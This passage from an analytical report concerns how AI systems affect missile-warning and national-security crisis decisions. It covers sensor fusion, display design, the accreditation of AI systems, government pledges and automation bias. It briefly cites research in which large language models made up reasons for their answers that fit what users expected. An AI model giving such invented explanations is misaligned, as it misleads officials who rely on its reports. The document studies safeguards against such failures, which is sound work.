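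They also recommend exercises called "consider the opposite". In one, people imagine how they would react if the same evidence pointed the other way, which makes them less likely to dismiss evidence that conflicts with their view. This exercise is well suited to countering selective trust. An analyst who is about to reject an AI alert because the model "has problems with bad weather" can ask whether she would have mentioned the weather if the model had reported no threat. Unlike ACH, the question takes only seconds, so crews might be able to use it during a short alert if they had practised it beforehand.

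Another easy measure is to name the alternative in the question, as in "How likely is an attack rather than an exercise?" Dhami and colleagues cite evidence that people's probability estimates are more accurate when questions do this. That fits Friedman's finding that officials lean towards whatever statement they are asked about.

### Using AI to challenge a group

AI might fill the challenger's role without the career risk a person would face. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, asked experts on technology and the region to work through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant. They concluded that such a system could suggest unfamiliar options, criticize the preferred strategy and check that the group had considered the main alternatives. This could counter the tendency to fix on the first option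 mentioned.

An AI assistant could also make groupthink worse. One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, because people might hesitate to contradict it. But the experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant had reached its recommendations, and weighed these against the views of the people in the room. That takes time, so using an AI to challenge a group's thinking may delay a decision even when it leads to a better one. These are Chivvis and Kavanagh's impressions from one workshop, and the assistant was imaginary.

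The agencies with the most money will probably have the most capable AI, and its advice may reflect their assumptions. If a defence ministry trains an AI system on its own doctrine to challenge assessments, the system could produce many objections without ever questioning that doctrine. Similarly, if one model writes an assessment and then criticises it, the flaws that caused errors in the assessment may also affect the criticism.

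If staff tell an AI critic to argue against every assessment, its objections can become a formality as easily as a human critic's can. They will also be as fluent when the assessment is right as when it is wrong. Officials may learn to skip the objections, or may find them persuasive and abandon a correct warning, which would be worse than having no critic.

More modestly, the model could add explanations to the analyst's list before anyone scores them. This would help with the step that the ACH experiments left out, and an analyst can easily cross out a silly suggestion. Having the model fill in the whole matrix is riskier, because the result would look like careful analysis even if no person had thought about any of the cells.

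An experiment could test whether a critic helps officials judge warnings. Researchers would give groups of officials the same ambiguous alerts, some of which were followed by an attack, and randomly assign each group an AI critic, a human critic or none. Members would estimate the probability of an attack before and after the criticism. A useful critic would move groups away from wrong judgements more than from right ones, whereas one that only spread doubt would move them away from both equally.

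## Safeguards in warning systems and crisis procedure

A crew with three minutes to judge an alarm cannot fill in a matrix of hypotheses, so armed forces have built checks into the warning equipment and procedures. The main checks for nuclear warning date from the Cold War, and machine learning could weaken the most important one.

### Two sensors and three conferences

Dual phenomenology pairs a satellite that detects the heat of a rocket motor with a radar that tracks the object itself. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater called it "a fundamental and critical design feature" of American missile warning. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* describes how STRATCOM uses it to set the threat level for a possible missile detected from space.

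Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack has drawbacks. If each sensor catches 99 percent of attacks, both will catch the same attack only about 98 percent of the time, and officers have to wait several minutes for the radar. The second sensor also confirms only that a rocket exists, so it would have confirmed the Norwegian research rocket of 1995.

In 1980, the satellites and the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts, including NORAD's. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so their duty officers could compare two separate calculations. For all other sensors, those officers saw only what NORAD sent. Officers could also check with the people who ran the sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes NORAD's command director contacting sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon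 opened a conference with NORAD and SAC.

There were three grades of conference. The figures come from Hart and Goldwater.

| Conference | Purpose | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Decide whether a detection might threaten North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Judge the threat and begin protecting the forces | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
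| Missile attack | Respond to a threat that persists | All senior officials, including the President | 0 |

This arrangement let a few experienced people deal with thousands of odd detections without waking the President. It could also work fast. According to the National Security Archive, one threat assessment conference in March 1980 ended after five minutes, once officers knew the Soviet missiles would land in Kamchatka. By then SAC had changed its readiness, and the President's airborne command post had begun to roll.

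Convening a threat conference could itself set military forces in motion. On 3 June 1980, every command post already thought the warning was false when the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. In response, Pacific Command began to launch its own airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

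### When two confirmations are really one

A machine-learning system can merge satellite and radar data into a single result, such as "missile, 0.97". According to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), armed forces want this because it reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and the system can keep working if a sensor fails. But a merged score hides the kind of separate readings that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and one strong signal may have produced most of the score.

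Richter and Tom think China may prefer such systems to strict dual phenomenology. Chinese military researchers have published several designs for merging sensor data, and most of their proposals for reducing false alarms are technical. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about misses. But journal articles are weak evidence of the rules that Chinese missile officers follow, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot be highly confident.

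Keeping two verdicts on the screen does not solve the problem if the same mistake can produce both.

| What the two AI outputs share | How both could be wrong | A check that avoids the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor | Two models read the same satellite feed, and sunlight fools both | A ground radar |
| Training data | Developers trained the satellite and radar models on the same simulated attacks, which left out research rockets | A list of announced launches |
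| A model | One model interprets the data from both sensors | A separate assessment of each sensor's data |

Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each raise a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both raise one on the same day about once in a million days. But suppose a flaw in their shared training data makes both systems mistake the same harmless launch for an attack on 1 day in 10,000. Each system still has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, so testing them separately would not reveal the flaw. Yet they raise a false alarm together about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often. After both alarms, an officer who had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000 should raise it to about 9 percent, not the 91 percent that would be correct if the causes were unrelated.

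Developers could test whether the two systems tend to fail together by running both on the same recordings of harmless launches and counting the errors they share. Richter and Tom suggest two signs that a military still checks one type of sensor against another: separate algorithms assess the data from each type, and the merged verdict plays only a supporting role. Even then, the check is hard to apply to cruise missiles and bombers, which give off much less heat than ballistic missiles.

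### What a warning display can do

Officers who see the machine's answer first can't know what they would have concluded without it. A display could hide that answer until they have recorded their own judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, everyone who received advice gave their own judgement first, so the task could not show whether this order helps.

Civilian experiments suggest that recording a judgement before seeing the AI's has mixed effects. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding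 first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Like the people who guessed at Heuer's blurred photographs, they may have become attached to their first answer. Recording a judgement first therefore protects an officer's independence, but it could also make her slower to accept a correct warning.

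The wording of uncertainty matters too. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare a screen that shows a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second, which describes a record instead of predicting the future. Including the number of cases would be better still, because nine out of ten is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

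Showing people an AI's confidence score may help them judge when to trust it, yet leave their decisions no more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, where people predicted strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Accuracy may have stayed the same because the participants knew little that the model didn't. A warning officer who can call a radar site or knows about a planned launch has a better chance of benefiting from the score.

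A display should also show where data is missing. A quiet stretch of border on a map may mean nothing is happening, or that clouds have blocked the satellite for two days. Displaying the time of each sensor's last report would let an officer tell the difference. Probasco and colleagues warn that units with poor communications may send little data, while one busy sensor can dominate the picture. Their warning is a good reason to show the gaps, but it isn't evidence that officers would notice them.

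An AI system's explanations for its warnings can mislead officials. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which large language models made up reasons for their answers, and these reasons tended to fit what users expected. They also cite research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. An officer who already fears an attack could ask why the system raised an alert and receive a convincing account unrelated to how it produced the alert. It is safer to show her something she can check, such as the image in which the system detected a missile launcher.

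Displays could also list alternative explanations with their probabilities, for example "missile 0.6, sunlight 0.3, unknown 0.1". Friedman found that officials lean towards whatever statement they are asked about, which supports this indirectly, but he did not test a warning display. The list should include "unknown", because developers cannot train a system to recognise explanations they have not thought of.

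Finally, the system could log every time an officer overrides it. Probasco and colleagues want military units to keep routine data on how they use such systems and how well they work. But a log of overrides alone would be misleading. If officers reject 50 alerts and 45 prove false, they seem to have good judgement, but they may have accepted another 100 false alerts that nobody counted. Officers might also stop overriding the system if only disagreement leaves a record that an investigator can use against them. The log should therefore cover acceptances too, with a short reason for each decision. The case for such logs rests on reasoning, not on a comparison of decisions made with and without them, and the bias prompts in the ELN workshop lack such a comparison too.

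### Users, designs and organisations

A good display will not help much if officers misunderstand the system or their service teaches them to obey it. Kahn and colleagues at CSET therefore recommend measures for users, technical design and organisations. They base their recommendations on accidents, several of them civilian.

They recommend qualification standards for users. Tesla drivers could get new driver-assistance features through a software update, with written notes but no exam. The American road safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Tesla issued an update with more alerts in December 2023, but by April 2024 the regulator was investigating whether it worked. A warning crew could face the same problem if a supplier changes a model's alert threshold overnight. Requiring crews to requalify after major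 updates would at least ensure that they learn about the changes.

Kahn and colleagues recommend following a consistent design philosophy and explaining any departure from it. Boeing generally lets pilots override the computer, while Airbus sets limits that pilots cannot exceed. Both approaches have good safety records. But two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing added software that it had not properly explained to pilots. Poor design can also produce a false warning when no sensor has made an error. In 2018, a confusing menu contributed to a false alert that told people in Hawaii to expect a ballistic missile.

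Organisations should review their policies as the technology and the mission change. The Army's Patriot rules suited a war with many enemy missiles better than one in which most aircraft were friendly. Probasco and colleagues add that commanders should set conditions for using a decision-support system and be ready to withdraw it when those conditions change. They also propose certifying whole units repeatedly and giving each unit an AI safety officer.

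These recommendations are sensible, but analysts can only infer from accidents what might have prevented them. Nobody has compared the errors of units that adopted these measures with those of units that did not.

### Explaining AI-derived intelligence to senior officials

More senior officials need different help because they may never see the system. After their exercise with British officials, Hughes and colleagues at CETaS proposed layered reports. A reader with no technical knowledge should be able to understand the main assessment, and an annex covering the system's performance and limits should be available on request. They also want standard terms for the limits of AI and guidance on when a report must mention that analysts used AI.

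Putting technical detail in an annex could keep it from overwhelming ministers. But few people open annexes, so the main text should include the system's most important limit, such as the fact that a third of its alerts are false.

Hughes and colleagues also recommend basic training for officials and short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings about AI-derived intelligence. They point to the Covid-19 pandemic, citing evidence to Britain's public inquiry that Prime Minister Boris Johnson had struggled with statistics and graphs. A briefing just before a meeting suits a crisis that develops over days, but a missile alert leaves too little time for one, so officials would need it months earlier, as part of regular drills.

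The most ambitious proposal from Hughes and colleagues is formal accreditation. A central programme would set minimum standards for robustness, security, transparency and records of known bias. Individual agencies would then test whether a system suits a particular problem, since a model that works well for one region may fail in another. Accreditation would also have to expire, because models can become less accurate as the data changes. In research that Hughes and colleagues cite, this happened to 91 percent of machine-learning models.

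Accreditation might also create a new risk, because an official who learns that a system has passed may stop asking how it performed on cases like the one in front of her. West Point cadets followed advisers more often when researchers merely described them as well tested. A certificate should therefore list the conditions under which the agency tested the system.

### Matching the response to the confidence

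Officials sometimes have to act before they know what a warning means. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), published by RSIS, an international studies school in Singapore, Dennis Phua proposes four questions for choosing a response. Can other governments see the response? Could officials reverse it if new information changed their view? Would it commit them to something they could not easily abandon? Would it rule out other choices before they are confident about what is happening?

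Phua gives the example of China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, which other governments could interpret as political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. Suppose that during a similar exercise, an AI system warns a nearby government that the exercise is cover for a blockade. After allowing for the system's past errors, the government's analysts put the chance that the warning is right at 20 percent. The government could consider the following steps.

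| Step | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates a commitment? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert duty officers and recheck the sensor data | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cancel leave and fuel ships in port | Perhaps | Yes | No | No |
| Send warships towards the exercise | Yes | Partly | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Publicly threaten force against a blockade | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Promise an ally military support | Probably | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

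At 20 percent, the government should take the first two steps at once and probably wait for better evidence before taking the last three. Under the earlier threshold formula, visible and irreversible steps need stronger evidence because they usually do more harm if the warning is false.

Visible steps can also weaken the evidence, because the neighbour may react to them. Suppose the neighbour normally disperses its missile launchers before half of its blockades but during only 5 percent of its exercises. If it disperses them now, the chance of a blockade rises from 20 to 71 percent. But if the government has already sent warships, a frightened neighbour might disperse its launchers during 40 percent of exercises, and the same movement should then raise the chance to only 24 percent. An AI system trained on ordinary exercises, with no data about the government's own ships, would still treat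 the movement as strong evidence of a blockade.

Phua accepts that delay may pose unacceptable risks in some crises, and he does not want governments to slow their warning systems. While they check a warning, governments can still take internal and reversible steps, such as waking the right people, questioning the sensor operators, connecting the advisers and preparing forces without moving them.

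This reply is persuasive if those steps gain useful time, but less so if the only effective response is visible or irreversible. Israel could not have called up its reserves secretly in October 1973, and waiting left its regular troops badly outnumbered. A Patriot crew with a minute to judge an incoming object can take cover, but that may not protect the people nearby. Phua's questions all concern the drawbacks of acting, so officials should also ask which options they will lose if they wait an hour. For air defence, they have to answer that question beforehand, in the rules about when a crew may fire.

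Phua argues for these questions in his RSIS commentary, but they have not been tested. Organisers could easily test them in a wargame by giving them to only some teams and including both real and false warnings. They should count late responses to real attacks as well as needless escalation.

### What governments have promised

By spring 2026, France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States had all said they would not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, according to Horowitz. The promises differ in scope. In a 2022 working paper, the three Western governments promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" could cover warning. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves open how much AI may shape the warning that leads to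 it.

American law has a similar gap. In December 2024, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That provision does not require a person to judge the warning independently. A separate Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it covers autonomous weapons, not warning systems.

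Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that both the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy and a United Nations draft on autonomous weapons mention automation bias. The declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, is voluntary, and Horowitz put the number of endorsing countries at sixty in spring 2026. The UN text was still under negotiation when Kahn wrote, and the expert group drafting it was due to report to a treaty conference in November 2026. Neither text gives outsiders a way to check how missile-warning crews use their software.

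Governments can also agree on what to do when a system goes wrong. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* includes a 1976 agreement between the two countries on "NUCFLASH" messages, named after the American codeword for such incidents. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the one the US and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters at sea. Probasco and colleagues suggest that regular reporting of AI failures could help rivals communicate when a malfunction looks like aggression.

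On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. During a false missile warning, the channel would help only if officials could reach each other within minutes and believed what they heard. A government that expects deception may treat a message about a malfunction as part of an attack, so the two sides would need to practise using the channel before a crisis.

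### Why a person in the loop is not enough

Most of these promises depend on a human taking part in the decision. Kahn argues that having a person oversee a machine creates a false sense of security, because the person may still rely on it too much. The Patriot crews showed this in 2003, when their approval did not stop the system's mistakes.

Kahn adds that human control can make things worse. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer is less likely to make a mistake than they are. But this example is a poor argument for letting software judge a nuclear attack, because the Navy can compare the computer with human pilots over thousands of launches, and nobody can do that for attack warnings.

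Officers can judge a warning independently only if they have evidence that has not passed through the same model. They also need to know how the system tends to fail, have time to check the warning, and be able to reject it without damaging their careers. An officer who sees only a score and has five seconds to approve it cannot judge the warning independently, even though a government could truthfully say that a human made the decision.

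A military could measure how well its officers distinguish false alerts from real ones by running realistic drills that mix false alerts with alerts of simulated attacks. If officers accept 95 of 100 false alerts, human review has removed only 5 percent of the errors. If they reject nearly every alert, they will also miss attacks. The drills should run on equipment with no connection to the live warning system, since the false alarm of November 1979 occurred when a simulated attack appeared on live warning displays.
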